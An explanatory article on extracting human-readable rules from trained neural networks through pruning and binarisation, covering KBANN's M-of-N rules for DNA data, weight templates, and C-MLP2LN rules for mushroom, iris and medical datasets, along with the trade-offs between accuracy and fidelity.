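# Extracting readable rules from trained neural networks by pruning and binarisation, and why the approach lost ground

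## From a trained network to written rules

An artificial neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer sets by working through examples. A network that has learned to tell malignant tumours from benign ones can give an answer for a new patient, but its numbers do not give a doctor a reason to check. Rule extraction tries to provide one by turning what the network computes into explicit statements, such as "if A and B, then C", which a person can read, dispute and apply by hand.

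*Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, a review by El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), found 81 distinct methods in 89 papers and dates the first method to 1988. Most of the methods suit small networks. Papers were plentiful in the 1990s, then declined, and have picked up again in recent years. The cause of the decline is unsettled. El Mekkaoui and colleagues tentatively suggest that interest in neural networks as a whole had waned. Another explanation is that once commercial software could build predictive models automatically, few people had a reason to do the slow work of interpreting them. Knowing how rules are extracted, starting with a single neuron, helps in judging between these explanations.

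### Neurons, layers and training

A neuron takes several numbers as inputs, multiplies each by a weight of its own, adds up the products and adds one further constant, the bias:

s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The neuron then passes s through an activation function f to produce its output, y = f(s). Mirkes (2020) uses this nearly universal formulation in *Artificial Neural Network Pruning to Extract Knowledge*. The activation function is commonly a smooth curve such as the sigmoid, which rises from 0 towards 1 as s grows. A step function has only two possible outputs and switches between them when s crosses a threshold. In Mirkes's version, the output is −1 if s is below 0, and 1 otherwise.

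Neurons are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the data, one number per feature. Each neuron in the first hidden layer computes an output from those numbers and passes it to the next layer, and the process repeats until the output layer produces the answer. Researchers call a network with one or two hidden layers shallow, and one with many layers deep.

Training adjusts the weights and biases to reduce a loss function, which measures how far the network's answers are from the correct ones. Backpropagation works backwards from the output to calculate the derivative of the loss for every weight, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Gradient descent then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats until the errors are few enough. Networks with step functions are hard to train this way because the slope of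 a step function is zero nearly everywhere, which gives no direction to move in. The usual solution is to train with a smooth function and replace it with the step function afterwards.

Training almost always produces weights that a person can't follow. The loss measures only errors, so readable weights score no better than unreadable ones that give the same answers.

### A neuron simple enough to read

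Consider a neuron with three yes-or-no inputs, coded 1 for yes and −1 for no. Every weight is 1, there is no bias, and the neuron applies Mirkes's step function to the sum of its inputs. That sum depends only on how many answers are yes.

| Yes answers | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 | −1 |
| 0 | −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 | −1 |

So the neuron computes "at least two of three". This is an M-of-N rule, which holds when at least M of N listed conditions are true. If the conditions are A, B and C, it is shorthand for three ordinary rules: A and B, A and C, B and C. The rule stays readable after small changes to the weights or bias. A weight of −1 on the third input replaces "C" with "not C". A bias of 1 changes the rule to "at least one of three", because one true condition now makes the sum 0, and the step function sends 0 to 1.

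Decimal weights make a neuron's rule hard to read even with three inputs. If the weights are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the neuron still computes "at least two of three", because no single weight exceeds the sum of the other two. If the first weight rises to 0.9, it exceeds the sum of the others, 0.8, and the output copies the first input regardless of the other two. A person has to do the sums to notice the change.

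A neuron with twenty yes-or-no inputs has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible input combinations. When its weights are numbers like 0.83, −0.27 and 1.46, which combinations cross the threshold depends on all twenty weights. A sigmoid makes rules even harder to extract, because the neuron then outputs a value between 0 and 1, and the next layer adds up these intermediate values. In the tutorial *Understanding the data*, Duch describes the usual way to limit the search, which is to try the inputs with the largest weights first, then pairs of them, and stop at some maximum number of conditions. This makes the search manageable but may miss rules.

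Making the twenty weights equal would help only partly. With every weight at 1 and no bias, the neuron just counts, computing "at least ten of twenty". That rule fits on one line but expands into 184,756 different sets of ten conditions, and hardly anyone could say what the neuron stands for. A person can name a neuron's output only when it has few inputs. Mirkes puts the limit at about three, with one input easy to interpret, two usually manageable, and three simple only once the weights are 1 or −1.

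### Pruning and binarisation

Pruning keeps the number of inputs small by removing inputs, neurons or connections from a network, usually with retraining, as long as the network still performs well enough. Mirkes describes a loop in which the computer trains the network, saves a copy, estimates how much the loss would change without each element, removes the element that matters least, and retrains the rest. When retraining can no longer bring the loss below a chosen threshold, the computer restores the last saved copy.

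Binarisation replaces continuous weights or neuron outputs with a few fixed values. Gorban, Mirkes and Tsaregorodtsev (1999), in *Generation of Explicit Knowledge from Empirical Data*, call the set {−1, 1} the best choice for weights, but add that a wider set is often necessary. Mirkes's later paper uses −1, 0 and 1. Stricter writers call a three-valued set "ternary", and *Efficient Ternary Weight Embedding Model* (2024) keeps the two terms apart. Setting a weight to 0 is the same as pruning the connection, since, as the 2024 paper notes, a weight of 0 in effect switches the connection off.

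Rounding the weights is not enough, because it can change what a neuron computes. The neuron with weights 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 copies its first input. Replacing all three weights with 1 makes it compute "at least two of three" instead, which changes its output in two of the eight possible cases. In a network with several layers, such errors carry from one layer to the next. Mirkes's procedure therefore fixes each changed weight at its new value and retrains the remaining weights to compensate. The resulting network, which Gorban and Mirkes call logically transparent, consists of neurons about as simple as the three-input one above.

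Most people prune or binarise a network to make it smaller, faster and cheaper to run, not to read it. Mirkes lists six uses of pruning, and only one, reducing the number of connections to each neuron, was introduced specifically to extract knowledge. Researchers simplify the weights of today's language models for the same practical reasons. In *The Era of 1-bit LLMs*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) presented a language model in which every weight is −1, 0 or 1, and reported savings in memory, energy and response time. (They call it "1-bit", although a choice among three values carries log₂3, or about 1.58, bits.) According to *Litespark Inference For CPUs* (2026), 2 billion weights take up about 8 gigabytes at 32 bits each and about 500 megabytes at 2 bits each.

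Zeros are common in such models. Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey (2026), in *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs*, measured 29 of them and found that zeros make up as much as 51.5% of the weights. The *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (2025) introduced a 2-billion-weight model in which 42% of the weights are zero, which still leaves more than a billion connections. Each weight is as simple as those of the three-input neuron, but that doesn't make the model easier to read.

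### Accuracy, fidelity and comprehensibility

Rules extracted from a network can be checked for accuracy, which is how often they give the right answer, and for fidelity, which is how often they give the same answer as the network.

Extracted rules can agree closely with a network and still be inaccurate. Suppose a network sorts 100 patients into ill and healthy and gets 60 of them right, and the rules extracted from it agree with the network on 95 of the 100, a fidelity of 95%. The rules can be right about at most 65 patients, which happens if all five disagreements fall on patients the network misclassified. If all five fall on patients it classified correctly, the rules are right about 55. Rules can also be as accurate as the network without agreeing closely with it. If a network and a rule set each get 90 patients right but are wrong about different people, they can disagree on as many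 as 20.

Extracted rules are guaranteed to match the network's accuracy only when their fidelity is perfect. *NN2Rules* (2022) presents a method that converts an entire network into a list of rules with 100% fidelity, and therefore exactly the network's accuracy. Its shortened lists are easier to understand but lose some fidelity and accuracy.

Comprehensibility is harder to measure, and in practice researchers count rules, or conditions per rule. Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026), in *NeuroRule*, count all the conditions in a rule set, and their experiments suggest that this total can be cut greatly with little loss of accuracy. They used an evolutionary search, which breeds and mutates candidate rule sets, to match a network's answers on heart disease data. In one version of the experiment, the resulting rule sets averaged 132 conditions. When the search also rewarded brevity,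 the average fell to 7, while accuracy on patients similar to those in the training data fell from 90.0% to 89.3%. However, the count is only a rough measure of how easy the rules are to understand. These rules may contain measurements multiplied by a coefficient or raised to a power, and seven such conditions are not obviously easier to follow than ten plain ones.

Accuracy and fidelity can also conflict. In *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, Bewley (2020) revives Zhou's 2004 argument that where the network is wrong, a rule cannot be both accurate and faithful to it. Zhou would prioritise accuracy if the rules will replace the network, and fidelity if they will explain a network that stays in use. In that second case, rules that are more accurate than the network are a bad sign, because they hide its faults.

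Extracted rules can be more accurate than the network they came from. In the heart disease experiment, Kodavanti and colleagues also tested patients with extreme measurements, who were not in the training data. The longer rule sets classified 82.9% of them correctly, compared with 77.7% for the network. This doesn't always happen. In one of the breast cancer tests, the network was more accurate, at 98.7% to 93.3%. The heart disease result is good for someone who wants a diagnostic aid, but it is a problem for someone auditing the network, because the rules leave out some of its errors.

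Rules that a person reads correctly off a fully simplified network reproduce that network exactly, so their fidelity to it is 100%. But retraining at each pruning step has altered the network, so the rules may describe the originally trained one poorly. Whether that matters depends, again, on the purpose. Gorban and colleagues say that explicit rules for solving a problem are often worth more to them than the solution itself, so in Zhou's terms they want to replace the network.

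### Reading the parts or questioning the whole

Much of this vocabulary goes back to *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995), which classifies methods along five dimensions: the form of the rules, how closely the method examines the network's internals, whether it needs a special kind of network or training, the quality of the rules, and how much computation it needs. Quality covers accuracy, fidelity, comprehensibility and consistency (how stable the rules are when the training conditions vary). Later writers have mostly sorted methods by how closely they examine the network's internals.

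Decompositional methods extract rules from individual neurons. For each hidden and output neuron, the method searches for combinations of inputs that switch the neuron on and writes each combination as a rule. It then substitutes the rules into one another until none mentions a hidden neuron. For example, if A and B together switch on a hidden neuron, and that neuron is enough to switch on the output, then "if A and B, the output is on" is a rule for the whole network. The procedure treats every neuron as either on or off, which is only roughly true of a sigmoid neuron, and it may have to search 2ⁿ combinations for a neuron with n yes-or-no inputs. Step functions make the on-or-off treatment exact, and limiting each neuron to three inputs reduces the search to eight combinations per neuron.

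Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box. They feed it inputs, record its answers, and train a simple surrogate model, such as a decision tree, on the pairs. According to *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018), Craven and Shavlik introduced the approach in 1994 and Andrews and colleagues named it. It works on any model, however large, but generally yields an approximation. In *From MLPs to Logic*, Alsowail, Ho and Mackie (2026) applied it to a breast cancer network with 94% accuracy. A decision tree trained to imitate the network gave 14 rules with 89% accuracy, and deleting three harmful rules raised this to 92%. Accuracy guided the deletions, so the remaining rules were better at diagnosis but did not necessarily match the network more closely.

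Andrews and colleagues also described a mixed class, the eclectic methods, which use knowledge of the network's weights or structure to help a rule-learning program.

Extraction by pruning and binarisation is a decompositional method. El Mekkaoui and colleagues would also call it "intrinsic", because it changes the network to make it readable. It therefore needs the training data and the freedom to retrain the network, while a black-box method can work without either. Kodavanti and colleagues extracted rules from their heart disease network by feeding it random inputs instead of the original patient data, though accuracy on patients like those in the training data fell from 90.0% to 83.5%.

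## Counting rules from networks that read DNA

In the early 1990s Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik, at the University of Wisconsin, built neural networks from rules that a colleague, Michiel Noordewier, had taken from the biological literature. They trained the networks to recognise signals in DNA, then extracted rules from the trained networks. *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) explains how to turn rules into a network, and *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) explains how to turn the trained network back into rules.

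### From a biologist's rules to a network

DNA is a string of the letters A, G, T and C. A promoter is a short stretch just before a gene, where a protein called RNA polymerase binds. Noordewier's rules classify a sequence as a promoter if it has two binding sites, about 10 and 35 letters before the start of the gene, and a suitable twist, or "conformation". Each feature has four alternative letter patterns. One pattern for the nearer site is TATAAT, and a sequence with only five of those six letters doesn't match it. The rules are so strict that they rejected all 106 sequences in the test set, including 53 promoters.

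Towell and Shavlik's program KBANN (short for the title of the 1994 paper) turns each rule into a neuron whose inputs are 1 for true and 0 for false. Every required condition gets a weight of 4 and every forbidden one a weight of −4. The neuron switches on when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold (the bias with its sign reversed), which is 4(P − ½) for a rule with P required conditions. For the rule "if B, C and D, and not E, then A", the threshold is 10. When the rule holds, the sum is 12 and the neuron's sigmoid output is 0.88. When any condition fails, the sum is at most 8 and the output at most 0.12. If several rules lead to the same conclusion, each gets its own neuron, and another neuron with a threshold of 2 switches on when any of them does.

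At this stage the network produces the same outputs as the rules. KBANN then adds connections with weights close to zero, so that training can make use of letters that are not in the rules. The promoter network has 228 inputs, one for each of four letters at 57 positions, and about 3,000 connections. Backpropagation adjusts all the weights and thresholds to fit the examples. It can, for instance, relax a pattern so that five matching letters out of six are enough.

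Reading the trained network assumes that every neuron's output is close to 0 or 1. It also assumes that training roughly preserves each neuron's meaning, so that the neuron for the nearer binding site still represents that site and its name can label the new rule.

### Searching for every sufficient set of inputs

The existing way to read such a neuron was the decompositional search for combinations of inputs that switch it on, which Towell and Shavlik call the subset method. Consider an invented neuron with seven inputs and a threshold of 6.35:

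| Input | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

No single input exceeds 6.35, but three pairs do: A and B, A and C, and B and C. The search leaves out any set that contains a smaller sufficient one. It also finds five sets of three, such as A, D and E, and two sets of four, such as A, E, F and G, which brings the total to ten rules for one neuron.

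To be sure of finding every rule, the search may have to check every set of inputs. Seven inputs form 2⁷ − 1 = 127 non-empty sets, and each further input roughly doubles the number. A neuron connected to all 228 inputs of the promoter network has about 4 × 10⁶⁸ such sets. Many are impossible because a position in the DNA holds only one letter. Ruling those out still leaves 5⁵⁷, or about 7 × 10³⁹, because a rule can require one of four letters or none at each of the 57 positions.

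Programs therefore limit the search. Saito and Nakano's 1988 method allowed at most four conditions per rule and still extracted more than 400 rules for just one of a network's 23 outputs. Towell and Shavlik's own version instead limited the number of rules per neuron, and produced over 300 rules for each DNA task.

Many of the rules in such lists were variations on one another. For example, four rules that each required a different three of the conditions B, C, D and "not E" could be replaced by one rule requiring at least three of the four. This suggested searching directly for rules of this form, called M-of-N rules.

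### The M-of-N algorithm

The algorithm treats inputs with similar weights as interchangeable. It has six steps, and the first four change the invented neuron as follows:

| After | A, B, C | D, E | F, G | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 4.1, 3.9, 4.0 | 2.1, 1.9 | 0.3, 0.1 | 6.35 |
| Grouping and averaging | 4.0 each | 2.0 each | 0.2 each | 6.35 |
| Dropping groups | 4.0 each | 2.0 each | removed | 6.35 |
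| Retraining the bias | 4.0 each | 2.0 each | removed | 7.0 |

1. **Group.** The program repeatedly merges the two closest weights or groups of weights, and stops when no two groups are within 0.25 of each other. Here three groups remain.
2. **Average.** Every weight in a group takes the group's average value.
3. **Drop.** The program removes any group that can never affect whether the neuron switches on. F and G fail to qualify by a narrow margin: if one of A, B and C is true and one of D and E, the sum is 6.0, and F and G together raise it to 6.4. The program therefore runs through the training examples, setting the group's contribution to zero each time. Suppose that no example changes the neuron's state. The group goes.
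4. **Retrain the bias.** The earlier steps may have shifted the points at which the neuron switches. A sum of 6.0 is now so close to the threshold that a standard sigmoid gives 0.41, which is neither on nor off. The program freezes the weights, makes the sigmoid at least five times steeper and retrains only the biases. If that moves the threshold to 7.0, a sum of 6.0 gives 0.007 and a sum of 8.0 gives 0.993.
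5. **Write the rule.** The neuron is on if 4.0 × (number true among A, B, C) + 2.0 × (number true among D, E) is greater than 7.0.
6. **Simplify.** The program looks for combinations that pass the threshold and finds two: "at least two of A, B and C", and "at least one of A, B and C, together with D and E". If removing the numbers would take more than five rules, it leaves the weighted version as it is.

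The two rules that replace the original ten disagree with the original neuron on 6 of the 128 possible inputs, all cases in which F, or F and G together, had decided the neuron's output. The running time of the whole procedure grows roughly with the cube of the number of connections per neuron, not exponentially.

### What the DNA experiments found

The second task was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between stretches of DNA that a cell keeps when making a protein and stretches that it cuts out. Towell and Shavlik used 1,000 of the 3,190 available sequences, each 60 letters long. They ran tenfold cross-validation ten times on each task, training on nine tenths of the examples, testing on the remaining tenth, and rotating which tenth was held out.

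They compared the M-of-N rules with rules from the subset method and from three programs that don't use a network. C4.5 learns a decision tree from the examples alone and converts it into rules. LINUS does the same but also receives the conclusions of the biologist's rules as extra inputs. EITHER edits the biologist's rules directly. It had results only for promoters because it can't handle rules containing "not".

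On promoters, the M-of-N rules were more accurate than those of all four competitors, with at least 99% confidence, and did not differ significantly from the networks. *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, by Alexander and Mozer, puts the rules' accuracy at 93–96%. The 1994 paper gives the networks' error on new sequences as 7.5% after training on 80 examples. Extraction gained much less on splice junctions, where the M-of-N rules and the networks were statistically indistinguishable from LINUS and from C4.5, a decision-tree program that used neither biological knowledge nor a neural network.

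| | Promoters | Splice junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the biologist's rules | 50% | 61% |
| Fidelity of the M-of-N rules | 99% | 93% |
| Fidelity of the subset rules | 87% | 86% |
| Size of the subset rule sets | 322 rules, 1,582 conditions | 364 rules, 1,072 conditions |

The fidelity figures are for the training examples, so they are probably too high for both methods. They also combine the network's right and wrong answers, for which fidelity differed greatly. When the promoter network was wrong, the M-of-N rules repeated its answer only 10% of the time, so they would be of little use for finding its mistakes.

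Towell and Shavlik call their rules "human comprehensible", which they measured mostly by counting rules and conditions. The M-of-N rule sets had fewer rules than the biologist's originals and about the same number of conditions, and the conditions per rule stayed within the limits that psychologists had proposed for human memory. But they counted the rules before the simplifying step, which can increase their number. They also read the rules themselves, but did not test them on biologists.

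A promoter network trained on all 106 examples yielded nine rules. One of the readable ones requires at least two of three given letters near the closer binding site and rules out certain other letters at the same positions. Five of the nine still contain numerical weights. In one of these, each match with a list of five letters adds 4.0, each match with a second list adds 1.5, each match with a list of unwanted letters subtracts 1.5, and the total must exceed 10. The paper describes the set as "somewhat murky", though far clearer than 3,000 connections. All the conformation rules had disappeared, and EITHER had dropped them too, which suggests that they were of little use for recognising promoters.

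### How much the biologist's rules contributed

The algorithm was designed for networks that start from rules. Towell and Shavlik wrote in an earlier paper, *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, that randomly configured networks violate the algorithm's assumptions. Craven and Shavlik (1993), in *Learning Symbolic Rules Using Artificial Neural Networks*, later applied it to ordinary networks with a training method that draws the weights into groups, and the rules did better on new examples than C4.5's. However, the hidden neurons of an ordinary network have no names, so a person has to work out what each one stands for.

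Expert rules helped most when examples were scarce. In the 1994 tests, Towell and Shavlik found that with small training sets, KBANN's error was about 20 percentage points lower than an ordinary network's on both tasks. With the largest training sets, KBANN was about four points better on promoters and two points worse on splice junctions. On promoters, it kept an advantage even when its starting rules contained one irrelevant condition for every two genuine ones. Missing conditions did more damage, and *A Framework for Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning* (Shavlik, 1992) reports that the advantage disappeared once more than about a quarter of the conditions were missing.

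Starting a network from bad rules could also be worse than starting it from random weights. In an artificial problem in the 1993 paper, the correct rule is "exactly two of these six features are present". Fifteen networks were each built from a different corrupted version of this rule. Seven of them could not fit their training examples, while an ordinary network with random starting weights learned the problem reliably from 47% of the cases. When a network did learn the problem, the M-of-N algorithm recovered the correct rules.

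The most damaging test for KBANN used no neural network. In *On the Informativeness of the DNA Promoter Sequences Domain Theory*, Ortega took the biologist's promoter rules, deleted the conformation requirement and allowed two mismatches in each remaining pattern. These loosened rules classified 99 of the 106 sequences correctly (93.4%). Ortega found the best number of mismatches using all 106 sequences, but a program that chose the number from 85 training examples still classified 92.5% of new sequences correctly, the same accuracy as KBANN's networks. So nearly all the information needed was already in the biologist's rules, and the network mainly helped by applying them less strictly.

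Still, Ortega based the two changes partly on the rules that Towell and Shavlik had extracted, which ignored conformation and often took the M-of-N form. Ortega understood the rules well enough to build a simpler classifier that worked as well as the network. This is better evidence that the rules were comprehensible than any count of their conditions, but the simpler classifier also left little reason to keep using the network.

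Mooney and Shavlik (2021), in *A Recap of Early Work on Theory and Knowledge Refinement*, concede that this line of research had less lasting impact than some other work of its time, but they do not say why. The learning curves suggest one plausible reason, which is that starting from expert rules helps less as data become plentiful.

### Weight templates

Alexander and Mozer, at the University of Colorado, reduced the computation needed for the search in another way, without expert rules. They code inputs as −1 and 1 and compare a neuron's weights with templates, each the ideal set of weights for one M-of-N rule. In a template for "at least M of N", N of the weights are p (or −p for a "not" condition), the rest are 0, and the bias is (1 + N − 2M)p.

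A neuron with k inputs has 2k × 3ᵏ⁻¹ possible rules of this kind, which is 393,660 for ten inputs and over 46 billion for twenty. The program can skip most of them, because the best template for any given M and N always uses the N weights with the largest absolute values and keeps their signs. It can also skip templates whose bias would have the wrong sign. That leaves 30 candidates for ten inputs and 110 for twenty. For each candidate, a formula gives the value of p that brings the template closest to the real weights, and the program picks the closest template overall.

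Recoding the invented neuron's inputs as −1 and 1 halves its weights and makes the bias 1.85. The closest of the neuron's 16 templates has p = 1.78 and represents the rule "at least two of A, B, C and D". This single rule is shorter than the two from the M-of-N algorithm, but it disagrees with the neuron on 8 of the 128 possible inputs instead of 6. It counts A and D equally, though D's weight is only about half of A's.

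The promoter data showed the same trade-off. Alexander and Mozer reduced an ordinary network to one rule, which requires a sequence to have at least five of 13 letters at given positions. The rule classified 87.6% of new sequences correctly, against 94.2% for the network. They accept that Towell and Shavlik's rules are more accurate, but object that weighted sums may be too detailed for people to reason with. On two other tasks, short rules were about as accurate as the networks. In predicting the party of members of the US Congress from their votes, the rules scored 95.9% and the network 95.7%. For breast tumours, the rules scored 95.2% and the network 95.8%.

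## Mushroom classification with weights pushed to −1, 0 or 1

Towell and Shavlik simplified a neuron's weights after training it. Duch, Adamczak and Grabczewski, at Nicolaus Copernicus University in Toruń, Poland, simplified them during training. Their 1997 paper, *Extraction of crisp logical rules using constrained backpropagation networks*, added two penalties to the loss function, so that of two networks giving the same answers, the one with simpler weights has the lower loss. They wanted "crisp" rules, which give a yes or no, rather than "fuzzy" rules, which hold to a degree. Their method is called C-MLP2LN because it constructs a multilayer perceptron (an ordinary layered network) and turns it into a logical network.

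### A loss function with two penalties

Duch, Adamczak and colleagues (2000), in *Neural methods of knowledge extraction*, write the loss as a sum of three terms:

E(W) = ½ Σ(Y − F)² + ½λ₁ ΣW² + ½λ₂ ΣW²(W − 1)²(W + 1)²

The first term sums the squared differences between the correct answers Y and the network's outputs F over all the training examples. The other two terms each sum a penalty over every weight W, and the constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each penalty counts.

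The λ₁ penalty pulls every weight towards zero. A weight survives only if removing it would raise the error by more than it lowers the penalty, so a larger λ₁ leaves fewer connections and shorter rules. But the penalty is greatest for large weights, which are often the ones worth keeping. The 2000 paper therefore offers an alternative, W²/(1 + W²), which levels off, so that a weight of 10 adds 0.99 to the sum instead of 100.

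The λ₂ penalty is zero when a weight is exactly −1, 0 or 1, and positive everywhere else. Between 0 and 1 it peaks at about 0.58, so under this penalty alone a weight of 0.5 would shrink to 0 and a weight of 0.7 would grow to 1.

### Training a neuron until it becomes logical

Training starts with one neuron for a class, with λ₁ at 0.00001 and λ₂ at 0. When the error stops falling, the program raises λ₁ tenfold, makes the neuron's sigmoid steeper, and resumes training. It repeats this until the error jumps, a sign that the penalty is now suppressing necessary connections. The program then lowers λ₁ slightly until the error recovers. Throughout training, it deletes connections with weights smaller than 0.1.

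The next stage sets λ₂ to the value of λ₁, then sets λ₁ to 0. It then increases λ₂ and the steepness until every remaining weight is within 0.05 of −1, 0 or 1. Rounding the weights at this point changes very little.

Training can normally sharpen a neuron's output by increasing its weights, but here the penalties keep the weights from exceeding 1, so the steepness β has to rise instead. The neuron's output is 1/(1 + e^(−βs)), where s is its weighted sum. A sum of 1 gives an output of 0.73 when β is 1 and 0.95 when β is 3. At the end the program sets β to about 1,000, which in practice makes the sigmoid a step function.

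The finished neuron has so few connections that a person can list the combinations of inputs that switch it on and write them down as rules. The program then freezes that neuron and trains a new one on the remaining data. The new neuron connects to its class's output with a weight of 1 if it adds rules, or −1 if it supplies exceptions to earlier rules that were too general. The program finds the most general rules first and stops when the network classifies every training case correctly, or when each new rule corrects only about one more case.

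The constructive version grows a small network from a single neuron, whereas pruning by sensitivity indicators starts with a trained network that needs explaining. Duch and his co-authors say that growing a network is faster and usually more accurate, and they recommend stripping down a large one only when someone wants the rules of that particular network. The rules from a grown network are judged by their accuracy, since there is no earlier network for them to match.

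### Four rules for 8,124 mushrooms

The group's best-known example is a set of 8,124 mushroom records, 4,208 of them edible and 3,916 either poisonous or not recommended. Each record has 22 attributes. One inedible mushroom, for example, has a smooth, white, convex cap and a pungent smell, leaves a black spore print and grows in urban areas. Every possible value gets its own yes-or-no input, which makes 118 inputs, nine of them for odour.

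According to Duch, Setiono and Żurada, in *Computational Intelligence Methods for Rule-Based Data Understanding*, a review from 2004, a single ordinary neuron can learn to classify all the records correctly, but it has too many non-zero weights to read easily. With a large λ₁, C-MLP2LN keeps only odour. A smaller λ₁ lets in the colour of the spore print, and a second neuron then supplies two more rules. A mushroom is inedible if any of the four rules holds:

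| Rule added | Attributes tested so far | Errors left | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Its odour is anything but almond, anise or none | 1 | 120 | 98.52% |
| 2. Its spore print is green | 2 | 48 | 99.41% |
| 3. It has no odour, its stalk is scaly below the ring, and its stalk above the ring is not brown | 4 | 8 | 99.90% |
| 4. It grows among leaves and has a white cap | 6 | 0 | 100% |

A neuron needs only three connections to compute the first rule. With inputs of 1 for present and 0 for absent, it can have weights of −1 for almond, anise and "none", weights of 0 for the other 115 inputs, and a bias of 0.5. The sum is then −0.5 for any of these three odours, which leaves the neuron off, and 0.5 for any other odour, which switches it on.

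All the errors in the table are inedible mushrooms that the rules classify as edible. The odour rule alone misclassifies about 3% of the inedible mushrooms, which is a lot for a rule with 98.52% accuracy. The fourth rule adds two attributes to catch eight records, a tenth of a percent of the data. It may be worth having here, though in many applications a rule that catches so few records would look like a fluke. Duch's *Extraction of logical rules and selection of features using neural networks* reverses the first two rules to give one that is easier to remember, in which a mushroom is edible if it smells of almond, anise or nothing and its spore print is not green. This rule makes 48 errors.

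These error counts come from the same records that produced the rules. The 2004 review adds that as little as 10% of the data is enough to derive the same rules, so they would do equally well on the other 90%. This is a weak test because the descriptions, taken from *The Audubon Society Field Guide to North American Mushrooms*, cover only 23 species, with an average of about 350 records each. A random tenth of the records will normally include every common species, so the remaining records mostly describe more of the same mushrooms. The guide warns that no simple rule can tell whether a mushroom is edible, and four rules for 23 species of *Agaricus* and *Lepiota* don't refute that warning.

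### Cutting measurements into ranges

A logical rule needs conditions that are either true or false. Mushroom attributes come as words, but most medical data come as numbers, so the usual solution is to divide each measurement into ranges, such as "small", "medium" and "large", and give each range its own input.

The positions of the cuts matter a great deal. Fisher's iris data, a standard test set since 1936, give the length and width of the petals and sepals of 150 flowers from three species. Dividing each measurement into three equal ranges works well: only three *versicolor* flowers get the same description as some *virginica* flowers, so rules can still reach 98% accuracy. Using two ranges makes 13 *setosa* flowers indistinguishable from flowers of other species, and using four makes 16 *versicolor* flowers indistinguishable from *virginica*. The 2004 review points out that three is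 a good number by pure luck.

C-MLP2LN can learn the cuts during training. It passes each measurement through two sigmoid neurons, one switching on at the lower end of a range and the other at the upper end, and subtracts the second output from the first to produce a smooth hump over the range. Backpropagation moves the two ends, and as the sigmoids get steeper, the hump turns into a rectangle with an output of 1 inside the range and 0 outside.

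On the iris data, the network in the 2000 paper ended up using two of the four measurements. The rules classify a flower as *setosa* if its petals are shorter than 2.55 cm, *virginica* if they are wider than 1.66 cm, and *versicolor* otherwise. They make three errors on the 150 flowers. A simpler set that uses only petal length makes seven.

The group's own decision-tree program, SSV, chooses cuts without a network, picking the value that separates the most pairs of cases from different classes. If three healthy patients have readings of 1, 2 and 3 and three ill patients have 4, 5 and 6, a cut at 3.5 separates all nine healthy–ill pairs, while a cut at 2.5 separates only six. When several cuts tie, the program takes the one that separates the fewest pairs from the same class.

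### Rules that flip

Duch and colleagues warn in the 2000 paper that crisp rules are less straightforward than they look, because a small change in one measurement can change the answer completely. The iris measurements are accurate to about 0.1 cm, so a petal that is really 1.65 cm wide may be recorded as 1.6 or 1.7. The rule classifies the flower as *versicolor* at 1.6 cm and *virginica* at 1.7 cm, with no indication that either answer is uncertain.

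One remedy is for the program to put each threshold in the middle of the interval over which the threshold can move without changing the number of errors. This helps when there is a gap between the classes, but not when they overlap.

Their more general remedy is to treat each measurement as uncertain. Instead of the single value x, they use a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution centred on x, with a standard deviation s that reflects the likely measurement error. The probability that the true value exceeds a threshold a is then approximately

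1/(1 + e^(−β(x − a))), where β = 2.4/(√2 · s)

With s at 0.1 cm, β is about 17. A petal measured at 1.7 cm then has a 66% chance of being above the 1.66 cm threshold, and one measured at 1.6 cm has a 27% chance. The rule reads the same as before, but the probabilities now show which flowers are close to the threshold.

The formula is a sigmoid again, so the remedy restores the smooth curve that training had turned into a step, and gradient descent can now fine-tune the thresholds. The method requires some extra arithmetic. For a rule with several conditions, it multiplies their probabilities, which is correct only if the conditions are independent. Duch and his co-authors admit that the conditions usually aren't independent, but expect the error to be small when the rules are simple.

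The best evidence that allowing for uncertain inputs helps comes from a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. The group had records of 1,167 men whom psychologists had sorted into 28 diagnostic classes. In tenfold cross-validation, crisp rules from FSM, another of the group's networks, matched the psychologists' diagnoses in 82–85% of cases. Allowing for uncertain inputs raised this to 90–92%. A neural network that yielded no rules reached 93–95%.

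### Results on medical records

The group's medical results show that rules can fit the data they were extracted from and still fail on new patients. The figures in the table come from the 2000 paper, the 2004 review and a collection of the group's results, *Logical rules extracted from data* (Duch, 2010). CART, like C4.5, is a decision-tree program.

| Data | C-MLP2LN rules | Accuracy on data used to find the rules | Accuracy on unseen cases | Decision trees on unseen cases |
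|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underactive thyroid | 3 | 99.89% | 99.36% | 99.36% (CART) |
| Appendicitis | 2 | 91.5% | 89.6% | 84.9% (CART and C4.5) |
| Return of breast cancer | 1 | 76.2% | 76.2% | 76.2% (SSV, same rule) |
| Liver and bile disorders | 49 | 83.5% | 63.2% | 68–75% |

The thyroid test is the most convincing, because the rules came from 3,772 patients seen in one year and were tested on 3,428 patients seen in the next. One rule diagnoses primary hypothyroidism when the hormone TSH is above one threshold and an index of thyroid hormone, FTI, is below another. Calling every patient healthy would be correct 92.7% of the time, but the rules made only 22 errors on the test set, an error rate of about 0.6%. The best ordinary neural networks had an error rate of about 1.5%. The 2004 review suggests that the diagnoses have sharp boundaries, which are hard to reproduce with smooth networks.

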